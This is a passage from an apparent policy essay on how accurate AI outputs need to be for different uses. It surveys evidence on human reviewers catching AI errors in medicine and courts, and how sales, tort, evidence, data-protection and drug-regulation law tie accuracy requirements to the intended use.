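Expertise helps people catch AI errors, as the mammogram experiment found. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, also reports that trainees and non-specialists are more likely to agree with wrong AI outputs. But relying on AI could weaken the skill that reviewers need. Sánchez describes a study of 19 experienced endoscopists in Poland, who check the bowel for growths that can become cancerous. Before their clinics adopted an AI detection tool, they found at least one growth in 28.4% of examinations. Afterwards, they found at least one in 22.4% of the examinations they did without the tool. The study compared two three-month periods, so differences between the patients in each period could explain some of the drop.

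People also defer to AI more when its output is harder to check, according to the review of medical education. Sánchez hypothesizes that this could explain why AI has helped more with screening than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the explanation directly. A screening tool marks a spot on an image, which a doctor can check by looking, but checking a written diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI-supported screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard screening, and cut radiologists' reading workload by 44%.

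An explanation might make a diagnosis easier to check, but its format matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 US radiologists 20 cases with scans. One group worked without AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's output in different formats, including mistakes the model made on its own.

| Format of the advice | Model's first diagnosis was right | Radiologists gave the same diagnosis when it was wrong |
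|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 25–31% |
| Five diagnoses in order of likelihood, with reasons | 65% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 30% |

(The ranges cover cases where the model's explanation was right and cases where it was wrong.)

Radiologists gave the model's wrong first diagnosis most often when they saw it with a list of alternatives, although the list might have been expected to make them think twice. The comparison is rough, because the model got seven cases wrong in that format and only four or five in the others. Some radiologists would also have given the same wrong diagnosis without any advice.

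Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 percentage points higher than the group working alone. Part of this gain came because the model was right more often in that format. When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases that the model got right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage. A separate analysis that adjusted for the model's mistakes still favoured step-by-step reasoning. So the evidence is mixed on whether the reasoning itself helped radiologists spot errors.

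The frequency of errors probably matters too, but these experiments didn't vary it. At least a fifth of the outputs were wrong in the mammogram, Pakistani, EduPanel and radiology studies. Errors are usually much rarer in everyday use, so people might stop expecting them and catch a smaller share. Lijo's AI reviewer also caught a smaller share when its instructions understated the error rate.

Time probably also affects how often people catch errors. The physicians in the Pakistani trial had an average of 12.5 minutes per case, more than many reviewers get.

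None of these experiments varied the stakes either, so they don't show whether people check more carefully when a mistake would do more harm. If people do, human review would by itself provide a stricter standard for serious decisions. The doctors judged simulated patients or past cases, so carelessness would have harmed nobody. Real consequences might make them more careful, but a high-stakes emergency can also leave less time to check.

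### Signs of copying in working hospitals

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* (Tao, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports the most reassuring result, from a trial with 2,069 patients and 111 specialists in ordinary clinics at two hospitals in western China. Two thirds of the patients first talked to a chatbot, which wrote the specialist a report with the patient's history, possible diagnoses and suggested tests. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report.

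If the doctors had been copying from the reports, their notes on these patients should have differed from their notes on the other third, but a classifier that Tao and colleagues trained to tell the two sets apart did little better than chance. The two sets also did not differ significantly in any of five parts of the notes, including diagnoses and treatment plans. Consultations were 28.7% shorter when the patient had used the chatbot alone beforehand.

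This is good evidence against wholesale copying but weaker evidence that specialists caught errors. Tao and colleagues planted no errors and didn't count how many mistakes the specialists corrected. A specialist who copies a correct diagnosis may write the same note as one who works it out independently. If 2% of the reports had contained a serious mistake and the specialists had copied every one, only about 28 of the 1,380 patients with reports would have been affected, probably too few to show up in this kind of comparison.

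Hospitals can also fail to notice that a tool performs badly overall. Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model before anyone had evaluated it independently. The model alerts doctors that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to an infection. Sánchez recounts that when researchers tested it on 38,455 hospital stays, it missed two thirds of the sepsis cases, and about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts for one patient at a time, so they can't easily notice a high error rate.

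### Invented cases in English courts

Court cases show how an easily checked error can get past several people. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) describes a case at the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes most criminal cases in England and Wales. On 21 April 2026, a senior prosecutor decided to continue prosecuting a boy for an offence he allegedly committed when he was 11. Her written record cited a nonexistent 2024 decision, *R v J*, three times. Six days later, a Chief Crown Prosecutor confirmed the decision to prosecute.

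The false citation was discovered only after the CPS gave the record to the boy's lawyers in October, more than five months later. The Guardian reported that it understood the citation had come from an AI answer to an internet search. The High Court's judgment, *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, doesn't explain how the citation got into the record.

The prosecutor said she had meant a real decision from 2009. Rose (2026), in *CPS puts another fictitious case before High Court*, reports that the judges found her explanation "unsatisfactory" but ruled that the error didn't affect the outcome. They examined the legal principles the record had attributed to *R v J* and rejected the boy's criticisms of them. The citation would still be a defect under a single standard of truthfulness. A decision-relative standard would treat it as less serious than an invented case that changed the result,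 but the CPS couldn't have known the error was harmless before anyone noticed it.

The CPS had made a similar mistake in an extradition case. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm and failures involving AI, dates the filing to June 2025 and records that the CPS blamed inadequate checking by a reviewing lawyer. According to the news site Legal Futures, the filing cited two authorities that didn't exist, and a barrister's later document repeated them. The court also missed the false citations when it considered whether to let the appeals go ahead. The barrister eventually questioned them, shortly before the other side did. The court found that these errors hadn't affected the result either.

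The CPS already required a person to check any AI results, and it says it doesn't use AI to make legal decisions, according to *Прецедент, якого не існує* (2026), an article in the Ukrainian newspaper Закон і Бізнес that relays the Guardian's reporting. Courts are adopting similar requirements, such as the Tenth Circuit's new rule on AI-assisted filings, but these rules work only if someone does the checking.

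### Why court records give no detection rate

The number of known cases is growing. Bot Mutiny's *Bureau Trawl Shared With Guardian Finds at Least 25 England and Wales* (2026) reports that the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments from 2026 and found at least 25 cases affected by undisclosed AI use or other problems with AI tools. In one, a dispute over $21 million, a barrister relied on an invented ruling. In another, a police officer told Microsoft's Copilot to write a victim's statement that would bring the highest sentence. The officer's request was a serious misuse of AI, but it is a different problem from a lawyer failing to notice an invented citation.

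*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) is a longer list that covers the whole United Kingdom. Lee, a barrister, knew of two or three cases in February 2025 and had 100 entries by October 2026, some of them suspected or disputed rather than confirmed. People without a lawyer account for 64% of the entries, and lawyers or law firms for 18%. Lee warns that these shares don't show which group makes more mistakes, because nobody knows how many people in each group use AI.

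A count of AI errors reported in published judgments depends on how many filings people write with AI, how many of those contain an error, how many errors the writers remove, how many of the rest a court or opponent notices, and how many of those appear in a published judgment. Very different detection rates can produce the same count. Suppose lawyers use AI to draft 10,000 filings, 500 of the drafts contain an invented case, and the lawyers correct 450 of those (90%) before filing. If courts notice and report half of the remaining 50, the public record shows 25 filings with invented cases. If lawyers instead use AI to draft 2,000 filings, 50 contain an invented case, and nobody checks them before filing, the record also shows 25 when courts report half.

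The growth of Lee's list could similarly reflect more use of AI, less checking by lawyers or more checking by judges. The true total is probably higher, because many lower-court rulings are never published. Errors that are easy to prove, such as invented cases, are also more likely to be recorded than omissions.

Auditing a known set of files would provide the missing total number of errors. After the extradition case, CPS managers reviewed 78 other cases handled by the same lawyer, although the results of such a review apply only to that lawyer's work. Two people could also check the same files separately. If one finds 40 errors, the other finds 30, and 20 are the same, there are probably about 40 × 30 / 20 = 60 errors in total, including 10 that both missed. This estimate will be too low if some errors are hard for everyone to spot.

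### Using AI to check for errors

Software can check every page without tiring, and researchers can test it on planted errors as they test people. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) introduced 100 errors into ten published psychology papers, some by inserting mistakes and others by deleting important information. Litvak then ran the papers through several versions of Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini, and through two commercial reviewing tools.

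The best system, GPT-5.5 with high reasoning effort, found 71 of the errors, and the worst found 30. Together, the systems found 93. Running the same model three times revealed no additional errors, but different models often found different ones, so a second AI check is more useful if it comes from a different model.

These figures depend on which errors Litvak planted. The models found nearly all the errors in an earlier set, so Litvak made them subtler. Nobody knows how closely the final set resembles the mistakes in real papers. Another language model decided whether each system had found a planted error, and Litvak checked only some of its decisions. The tests took place between March and June 2026, and newer models may do better.

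Litvak didn't measure false alarms, which could take up a lot of a reviewer's time. GPT-5.5 made 512 comments on the ten papers, or about 51 per paper, while finding about seven planted errors in each. The other comments could be repetitions, real faults in the original papers or mistakes. At two minutes per comment, a person would need about 100 minutes to review the comments on each paper.

All seven errors that no system found were omissions. In one paper, Litvak had removed the statement that the researchers had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged the omission. The systems had only the altered papers, whereas software checking an asylum summary could compare it with the transcript. But Litvak cites a 2025 test in which models did badly at identifying deleted passages even with both versions.

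An agency could measure its own detection rate by deleting important facts from summaries of closed cases. It could then count how many of the deletions its caseworkers notice in the time they normally have, with and without help from the software.

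## How sales, tort and evidence law tie accuracy to use

An agency that measures how many errors its caseworkers miss still has to decide how many it can accept. Courts have long dealt with similar questions about goods, audit reports and expert testimony, and their answers often depend on the intended use.

### Shoes for walking and shoes for climbing

American sales law has two default promises about the quality of goods, both from the Uniform Commercial Code (UCC), a model statute whose sales rules almost every state has adopted. The first, merchantability, is in section 2-314, reproduced in the New York State Senate's *Implied Warranty*. Goods from a regular dealer must be fit for their ordinary purposes and "pass without objection in the trade". Under the official comments, which the D.C. Council publishes with its version of the code, the standard is what is generally acceptable in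 that line of trade, and price is a good guide when the expected quality is in doubt.

The second promise, in section 2-315, is fitness for a particular purpose. It applies only if the seller has reason to know what the buyer needs the goods for, and that the buyer is relying on the seller's skill or judgement to choose them. The comments on the D.C. Council's page give the example of shoes. People generally use shoes to walk on ordinary ground, but a seller may know that a customer has chosen a pair for climbing mountains. The buyer doesn't have to state the purpose if the circumstances make it clear. A buyer who insists on a particular brand isn't relying on the seller's judgement, so the promise doesn't apply.

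Courts have read "particular purpose" broadly. A law-firm note published by TAGAlliances describes a lift table that its owner used for ordinary lifting, but in a wet environment. The manufacturer had known about the wet conditions, and a federal appeals court upheld damages after the table failed.

Merchantability is close to a single standard for all uses, although it rises as the trade improves, while fitness for a particular purpose depends on the decision the product will inform. Suppose a company's software summarises asylum interviews and omits an important fact from 3% of its summaries. If competing products do no better, the software is probably merchantable. But if the agency buying it explained that caseworkers would use the summaries to decide claims, and asked the company to recommend something suitable, the same 3% could breach the warranty of fitness. An agency that chose the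 software itself from a benchmark ranking would have a much weaker case.

Many AI systems fall outside these rules for two reasons. First, the UCC's sales rules cover goods, meaning movable things. In *Advent Systems v. Unisys* (1991), a federal appeals court treated software as goods, comparing it to music that becomes a commodity once it is on a disc. But a customer who sends questions to a model over the internet receives nothing movable, so a court may well treat the contract as one for services. Second, sellers can exclude both promises with a conspicuous written disclaimer, and AI companies' standard terms commonly contain one.

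Both obstacles can be avoided. Under Britain's Consumer Rights Act 2015, digital content that a consumer pays for must generally be fit for any purpose the consumer has made known to the trader, and the trader can't contract out of this. An agency isn't a consumer, so this rule doesn't protect it, but it could negotiate a contract in which the seller promises that no more than 1% of summaries will omit a fact of a listed kind. A court would then have a specific error rate to apply.

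A buyer's own checks can weaken its claim against the seller. According to the comments on merchantability, if the buyer examined the goods and should have noticed the defect, what it did next can bear on whether the defect caused the loss. If the same reasoning applied to software, a law firm that filed an AI-drafted brief citing an invented case might struggle to blame the seller, because a single search would have shown that the case did not exist.

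### Advice for a known reader

People also act on information from people who have sold them nothing. In *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency wanted to know whether a client, Easipower, could be trusted with contracts worth £100,000 a year. Easipower's bank replied that the company was good for its "ordinary business engagements", but that the figures were larger than it was used to seeing. Easipower failed, and the agency lost more than £17,000. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, held that someone who gives careless advice can owe damages to a person who reasonably relies on it, even without a contract. The agency still lost its case because the bank had given its reference "without responsibility".

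In the United States, many courts follow section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of court-made law. Its first part, quoted in a court opinion on the New Mexico legal database NMOneSource, covers people who, in the course of business, supply false information to guide others in their business. They are liable for financial losses from "justifiable reliance" on that information if they didn't take reasonable care.

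The second part, in CounselStack's *Badische Corp. v. Caylor*, limits who can claim. The claimant must belong to a limited group whom the supplier meant to guide, or knew the recipient meant to guide, and must have relied on the information in the transaction the supplier had in mind or one very like it.

These limits matter to auditors because thousands of investors may read the same report. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992, on SCOCAL), California's highest court held that auditors owe a general duty of care only to their client. Other people can claim for a negligent misstatement if they relied on it in a transaction the auditor intended to influence. Greaney's *Economic Harm* describes a Massachusetts case in which a company agreed in May 1991 to buy shares in Gulf Resources, allegedly relying on KPMG's audit of the previous year's accounts. Gulf filed for bankruptcy in 1993 and the shares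 became worthless. The court ruled for KPMG, which hadn't prepared the audit with that purchase in mind.

An auditor whose report circulates widely is much like a scientist addressing the public, for whom John recommended a high fixed standard. Section 552 instead frees the auditor from liability to most readers. It could similarly protect the developer of a general-purpose model, but a deployer that builds a tool for one task knows both the reader and the transaction.

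The rule also leaves out many of the people whom AI errors hurt most. If a wrong summary leads a benefits agency to refuse a claim, the claimant suffers the loss, but section 552 protects the agency because it relied on the summary. English law has sometimes gone further. In *Spring v Guardian Assurance* (1994), the House of Lords let a man sue over a careless reference that had kept him from getting work, although it was the prospective employer who had relied on it.

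### An airline's chatbot

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight. The website's chatbot told Moffatt that customers could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket being issued, even if they had already travelled, but it linked to a page with the opposite rule. Moffatt paid $1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the reduction, and was refused. Rivers (2024) decided the dispute in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* for British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims.

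Rivers treated this as negligent misrepresentation. Because Air Canada was selling Moffatt a service, it owed Moffatt a duty to take reasonable care that what it told customers was accurate and not misleading. The airline argued that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told people. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission", since the chatbot was part of Air Canada's website. Air Canada also pointed out that the right answer was on the linked page. Rivers replied that customers had no reason to think one part of the website was more reliable than another, or to check one against the other. Air Canada had to pay $650.88 in damages, and $812.02 in total with interest and fees.

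This is a simple case for a decision-relative standard because the airline knew that a customer asking about refunds was deciding whether to buy a ticket. If a general chatbot had given the same wrong answer to a trivia question about airlines, probably nobody would have lost money.

But Rivers didn't consider how often the chatbot was wrong. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how the chatbot worked, so it may not have been a language model. If the airline had shown that the chatbot answered 99.9% of refund questions correctly, the tribunal would have had to decide whether that amounted to reasonable care. The decision offers little guidance on that, and as a small-claims ruling it doesn't bind other courts.

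### A warning that worked

OpenAI did put forward evidence of its care in *Walters v. OpenAI*, which a Georgia court decided in May 2025. Goldman's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* describes the case. A journalist, Riehl, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit, and ChatGPT wrongly stated that Mark Walters, a radio host, had been accused of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Riehl suspected a mistake and established within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. Walters sued for defamation.

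Walters lost on three grounds. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact. Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI took less care than a reasonable publisher would, and OpenAI's expert testified, without contradiction, that its efforts to reduce such errors were "industry-leading". Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damage. The court refused to treat releasing a model known to make mistakes as negligent in itself, because that would make OpenAI liable for every mistake, however careful it had been.

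Moffatt and Walters brought different claims under different countries' laws, so their cases don't show that a disclaimer would have protected Air Canada from liability. Moffatt also lost money after believing the chatbot, whereas nobody lost money over the ChatGPT output, which Riehl didn't believe. But both decisions depended on what the reader of the output could reasonably believe.

Goldman points out that if a general disclaimer is enough to defeat a defamation claim, this kind of lawsuit has no future. Such a disclaimer is also nearly useless to readers, because a warning attached to every answer, like the same probability assigned to every answer, can't help them tell the false ones from the true ones. According to AEI, an American think tank, ChatGPT's responses to Riehl also included warnings that it couldn't open the link to the complaint and had no information about the period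 when the complaint was filed. Those warnings concerned this particular answer and gave Riehl a good reason to check it.

Goldman also has doubts about judging OpenAI by the standards of its industry. OpenAI is large enough to set those standards, so it will probably always meet them.

### Software as a product in Europe

Warnings count for less under the European Union's new product liability directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853. EU countries must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it applies to products put on the market after that date. It replaces a 1985 directive that left unclear whether software was a product. The new one explicitly covers software, including AI systems and software used over the internet, but not free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity.

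Under the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A court must consider, among other things, how people can reasonably be expected to use the product and the needs of the group it is meant for. The preamble gives life-sustaining medical devices as an example of products that justify especially high expectations, so the standard rises with the possible harm. The injured person doesn't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless.

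Foreseeable use includes some misuse, and the preamble gives the example of a machine operator whose concentration lapses. A doctor who stops checking an AI dosing tool because it is usually right seems comparable, so a developer might have to design for automation bias instead of blaming the doctor for it. The preamble also makes clear that a warning alone can't make a defective product safe, and manufacturers can't exclude their liability by contract.

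The directive covers only death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to certain property and data. A wrong dose that injures a patient could qualify. The directive doesn't compensate purely financial losses, so a wrongly refused benefit would not qualify unless the refusal caused the claimant a medically recognised illness.

It is also unclear how far the directive applies to false text. Its preamble excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. In a 2021 case under the old directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that wrong advice didn't make a printed newspaper a defective product. The Austrian newspaper had advised readers with rheumatic pain to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes, and a reader who followed the advice suffered a toxic skin reaction.

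The maker of a chatbot that gave the same advice could escape liability on the same reasoning if a court treated the answer as information. A court could instead treat the software as the product and its dangerous answers as signs of a defect. This second reading seems more convincing for a tool sold to calculate doses, since its whole function is to produce a correct dose. It is harder to apply to a general chatbot that someone happens to ask about horseradish.

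### Evidence that suits the question

In US federal courts, Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence governs whether an expert may testify. The side offering the expert must show that, more likely than not, the testimony will help the judge or jury, rests on sufficient facts, and uses reliable methods that the expert has reliably applied to the case. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow* (1993), the Supreme Court explained that a method can be valid for one purpose and not for another. For example, knowledge of the moon's phases can show whether a night was dark, but not whether someone was likely to behave irrationally that night.

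An aggregate score is therefore not enough. Suppose a face-matching system is right on 99% of 9,000 clear photographs and 70% of 1,000 blurred ones. Its overall accuracy is (8,910 + 700) / 10,000 = 96.1%. If the case depends on a blurred image from a security camera, the relevant figure is 70%.

Rule 702 clearly applies when an expert relies on AI, but less clearly when there is no expert. For example, a police officer might report the result of a face-matching program without knowing how the program works. The federal judiciary's evidence committee drafted a new Rule 707 to cover such cases. Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, sets out a version revised after public comment. It would apply Rule 702's four tests to AI output that would count as expert opinion if a person gave it. The side offering the output would ordinarily have to bring an expert to explain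 how the system produced it, and would have to give the other side notice.

Under the committee's draft note, judges would normally consider whether the training data represented the population involved in the case, whether anyone had validated the system in sufficiently similar circumstances, and whether people independent of the developer had evaluated it. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude that result. Studies showing "a low rate of error" could overcome that problem, though the note gives no figure for "low".

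Rule 707 is not in force, and its prospects are poor. Public comments were divided. The American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association argued that courts were already hearing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. The Justice Department thought Rule 702 already covered AI evidence, according to Williams's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026). In May 2026 the committee decided to hear from technical experts before putting its revised version out for comment. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that the rule was then more than three years from taking effect in any form. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project. In Canada, Ontario was still going ahead with civil rules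 on AI-generated evidence and expected to have a text that month, according to Wilbur's *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (2026).

Solum (2026), in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, reproduces an abstract in which the law professor Jeffrey Bellin argues that no current rule squarely prevents a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit. An officer generally can't repeat what another person said out of court, because that is hearsay. Bellin would extend the hearsay rule, with its many exceptions, to statements by AI. The committee thought hearsay a poor fit, because the usual remedy is to cross-examine the person who made the statement, and nobody can cross-examine a program. The committee's own approach works best for systems that do one task repeatedly, because someone can measure their error rate. An officer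 who asks a chatbot who committed a crime is unlikely to have such a figure.

Rule 702 applies the same test in a dispute over a parking fee and in a murder trial. The standard of proof, which is applied later, depends on the stakes. A civil court usually decides for whichever side is more likely to be right. This confidence threshold of 50% makes sense if a mistake either way is equally bad. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. If a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10 / 11, or about 91%. Judges rarely put a number on "beyond reasonable doubt", but the reasoning is the same as for a benefits agency deciding when to refuse a claim. No piece of evidence has to reach the threshold alone, so a face match that is 80% likely to be right can support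 a conviction if there is enough other evidence.

### How many errors are too many?

The rules on liability differ in how much the supplier has to know about the use, and in whether a warning helps.

| Rule | Link to the use | Must the injured person have relied on the supplier? | Effect of a warning or disclaimer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merchantability | Ordinary purposes | No | Can exclude the promise |
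| Fitness for a particular purpose | A purpose the seller has reason to know | Yes | Can exclude the promise |
| Negligent misstatement (section 552) | A reader and transaction the supplier has in mind | Yes, justifiably | Can make reliance unreasonable |
| EU product liability directive | Reasonably foreseeable use | No | Can't by itself make a defective product safe |

A deployer with one use in mind can be liable under every rule in the table. A developer of a general-purpose model is most exposed to liability under the last rule, because it can foresee that people will ask about medicines, even if it doesn't know who will ask or when. None of these rules amounts to the general duty of truthfulness that Wachter and colleagues propose, since a false statement usually doesn't give anyone a legal claim unless it causes harm.

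The rules rarely specify an acceptable number of errors. American judges sometimes derive one indirectly from the formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), under which a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the loss. Suppose checking its chatbot's answers about refunds would cost an airline $20,000. If each error costs a customer $650.88, as in Moffatt's case, the check is worth paying for once it prevents about 31 errors. If an average error cost $65,000, preventing one would be enough.

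That calculation influences a company only if people bring claims. If one misled customer in ten did so, an airline that looked only at its own payouts would adopt the check only once it could prevent about 307 errors. Moffatt had a screenshot of the chatbot's answer, but many people never find out there was an error.

Liability also comes after the harm. Rule 702 lets a judge exclude unreliable evidence before a jury hears it, but it applies only in court, and most AI summaries in clinics and benefits offices will never reach one. Data-protection law requires personal data to be accurate for the purpose of its use, even if no one has lost money.

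## How regulators tie accuracy to use

Article 5(1)(d) of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires personal data to be accurate and, where necessary, up to date. Organisations must take every reasonable step to correct or erase data that are inaccurate "having regard to the purposes for which they are processed". Britain kept this wording in its own version of the law after leaving the EU.

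The same fact can be accurate enough for one purpose and not for another. A patient's address from 2019 is fine in a record of past addresses, but a hospital should check it before mailing test results there.

### Accurate records and accurate systems

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data-protection law in Britain, distinguishes two meanings of "accuracy" for data produced by AI in its guidance *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023). In the legal sense, accuracy concerns whether the data about a person are right. Statistical accuracy is how often the system is right across all its outputs. If a tool that reads application forms gets 99% of birth dates right, its statistical accuracy is high, but one applicant in 100 still has a wrong birth date on file and can ask for a correction.

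A system doesn't have to be right every time to comply with the law. Many outputs are guesses, and the ICO tells organisations to record them as guesses and note where they came from. Suppose a model estimates a 70% chance that a claimant lives abroad, but the claimant lives in Leeds. The file is wrong if it reads "lives abroad", but it can be accurate if it gives the 70% figure as a model's estimate. Jeffrey similarly thought scientists should report probabilities and leave the decision to others.

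Even when an organisation labels an AI output as a guess, data-protection law still requires it to treat people fairly. The ICO takes this to mean that a system that draws conclusions about people must be "sufficiently statistically accurate for your purposes". The organisation has to consider how a wrong conclusion would affect its decisions.

The ICO gives no figure for "sufficiently", but warns against relying on overall accuracy. It recommends measuring each kind of mistake separately and concentrating on the worse one, which for a CV filter might be rejecting a qualified applicant. The ICO also says organisations should monitor a system more often when its mistakes would affect people more, and decide for themselves how far its performance can fall before they retrain it. The guidance has been under review since Parliament changed the law in June 2025.

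### Information and inspiration

In 2024 the ICO consulted on how the accuracy rule should apply to generative AI. Under the approach in its *Generative AI third call for evidence*, an organisation must establish what it will use a model for before deciding whether the outputs need to be accurate. A model that suggests storylines to game designers is allowed to invent facts about real people, but one that summarises customer complaints must produce summaries that both reflect the documents and are right about the customer. If a customer's file wrongly states that she missed two payments, a summary that repeats the error meets the first requirement but not the second.

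Under the ICO's general rule, the more an organisation uses a model to make decisions about people, or the more users rely on it for "information rather than inspiration", the more accuracy matters.

Cripps, a law firm that responded to the consultation, objected that people often want both at once. A journalist might ask a chatbot for angles on a profile of a local councillor and then print one of its inventions as fact. Cripps also argued that purely creative uses aren't low-risk, citing research on how AI-generated images of bodies affect young people. That example is weaker because an idealised picture can do harm without containing inaccurate information.

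The ICO had partly anticipated the first objection. It expects developers to research whether people use a model as intended, and suggests analysing their queries, labelling outputs or showing confidence scores. These measures are easiest for a deployer that has chosen one use, such as summarising complaints, and much harder to apply to a general chatbot, where a user can move from collecting ideas to checking facts within one conversation. A fixed minimum standard of truthfulness would remove the need to guess which of the two the user was doing.

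Respondents also disagreed about who is responsible for accuracy. Generative AI developers told the ICO that deployers and end users were chiefly responsible, because they alone define the purpose. A respondent from financial services said developers were still primarily accountable for the quality of the output. The ICO largely kept its position in its response, *Accuracy of training data and model outputs*, and called for clear communication between developers, deployers and users.

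One law firm warned that if disclaimers are enough to comply, developers may put less effort into making models accurate. The ICO expects more than a disclaimer. If a model isn't accurate enough for some uses, its developer should prevent those uses, for example through customer contracts. But when respondents asked for examples of sufficient measures, the ICO said only that it would consider them for future guidance. It had received little evidence about which technical measures work.

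### Seven steps for evidence about a drug

America's FDA, which regulates both medicines and medical devices, has set out a more detailed way to match evidence to a decision. Its draft guidance, *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025), covers AI outputs that support decisions about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. It recommends seven steps and illustrates the first three with an imaginary "Drug A".

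1. Define the question. Drug A can cause a life-threatening reaction, so everyone in earlier trials spent 24 hours in hospital after a dose. Some of them turned out to be at low risk. The company wants to know which participants in a new trial can go home.
2. Define the context of use. An AI model will predict each participant's risk from baseline characteristics and laboratory results. Nothing else will determine who goes home.
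3. Assess the model risk. This combines the model's influence on the decision with the consequence of a wrong decision. Both are high for Drug A, because the model decides alone and a participant could have the reaction at home without proper treatment. The model risk is therefore high.
4. Plan how to show that the model is credible for this use. The company describes the model, its training data and how it will test the model on separate data. FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models than for low-risk ones.
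5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for this use.

In a second example, a manufacturer wants AI to check from images whether vials of "Drug B" contain the right volume. The consequence is again high because a wrong volume could lead to medication errors. But staff also measure a sample from each batch. This other evidence leaves the model with little influence, so FDA rates the model risk as medium.

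Both examples stop at step 3, because FDA thinks the right tests depend on the details of each drug programme, so they don't show how to turn a high rating into a required error rate. Suppose the company and FDA agreed that no more than one in 1,000 of the participants sent home should have the reaction. To show this with 95% confidence, the company would need about 3,000 participants whom the model rated low-risk, none of whom had the reaction. Many trials have far fewer participants. According to RAPS, an association for regulatory affairs professionals, an FDA official said that companies had asked for practical examples.

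A company whose evidence fell short at step 7 could test the model more rigorously, add training data, add safeguards, change its approach or abandon the use. It could also reduce the model's influence by adding other evidence, for instance by having a doctor approve every discharge. That would lower the risk rating, but it might not protect participants much if the doctor usually followed the model, as many did in experiments with planted errors. FDA partly deals with this by recommending that companies test how well the person and the AI perform together whenever the planned use includes a human.

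The draft doesn't cover AI that a company uses to write a regulatory submission, unless this affects patient safety, drug quality or the reliability of a study's results. That excludes some of the text that language models are most likely to write. The recommendations are also for companies and others who produce evidence, not for the FDA staff who read it. Those staff have their own language model, Elsa, for tasks such as writing and summarising reports (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*).

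FDA hadn't finalised the guidance by mid-2026, and even a final version wouldn't be legally binding. FDA's *Artificial Intelligence for Drug Development* web page still listed the guidance as a draft, and Drug Discovery News listed it as awaiting finalisation. Bilodeau reported in July that the departures of FDA's commissioner and chief AI officer had made it unclear how quickly the agency would carry out its AI plans, although the acting commissioner called AI a top priority.

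### One high standard for credit reports

The US Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 sets a single high standard of accuracy for a whole class of uses. When a reporting agency supplies a report about a person for decisions on credit, insurance, employment or certain other matters, such as renting a home, the agency must follow "reasonable procedures to assure maximum possible accuracy".

The duty is to follow reasonable procedures to assure "maximum possible accuracy", so a false report isn't necessarily a breach. The procedures in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) weren't reasonable. TransUnion, a credit bureau, sold businesses an alert that a customer's name matched one on a government list of terrorists, drug traffickers and other serious criminals, but it compared only first and last names. In 2011 a car dealer refused to sell Sergio Ramirez a car after seeing such an alert, and he sued on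 behalf of 8,185 people with alerts in their files. The jury found against TransUnion. Jurors didn't need to decide how many false matches would have been acceptable, since comparing dates of birth was an obvious further check.

The Supreme Court then ruled that only 1,853 of these people could claim damages in federal court for the careless matching, because TransUnion had sent their reports to businesses. The other 6,332 also had misleading alerts in their files, but no business had seen them. Under the GDPR, by contrast, an organisation can be in breach for holding inaccurate personal data, even if it has not shared them.

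Several US appeals courts also treat a report as inaccurate if it is literally true but misleading enough to affect a credit decision. A report might correctly list a lawsuit against someone but omit that the person won. So reporting agencies can be liable for some omissions that a ban on negligent falsehoods would permit. A company that used a language model to write background reports on tenants would probably have to meet the same standard as one whose staff wrote them. A good benchmark score wouldn't be evidence that the company had checked the facts about a particular tenant.

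### Information that influences policy

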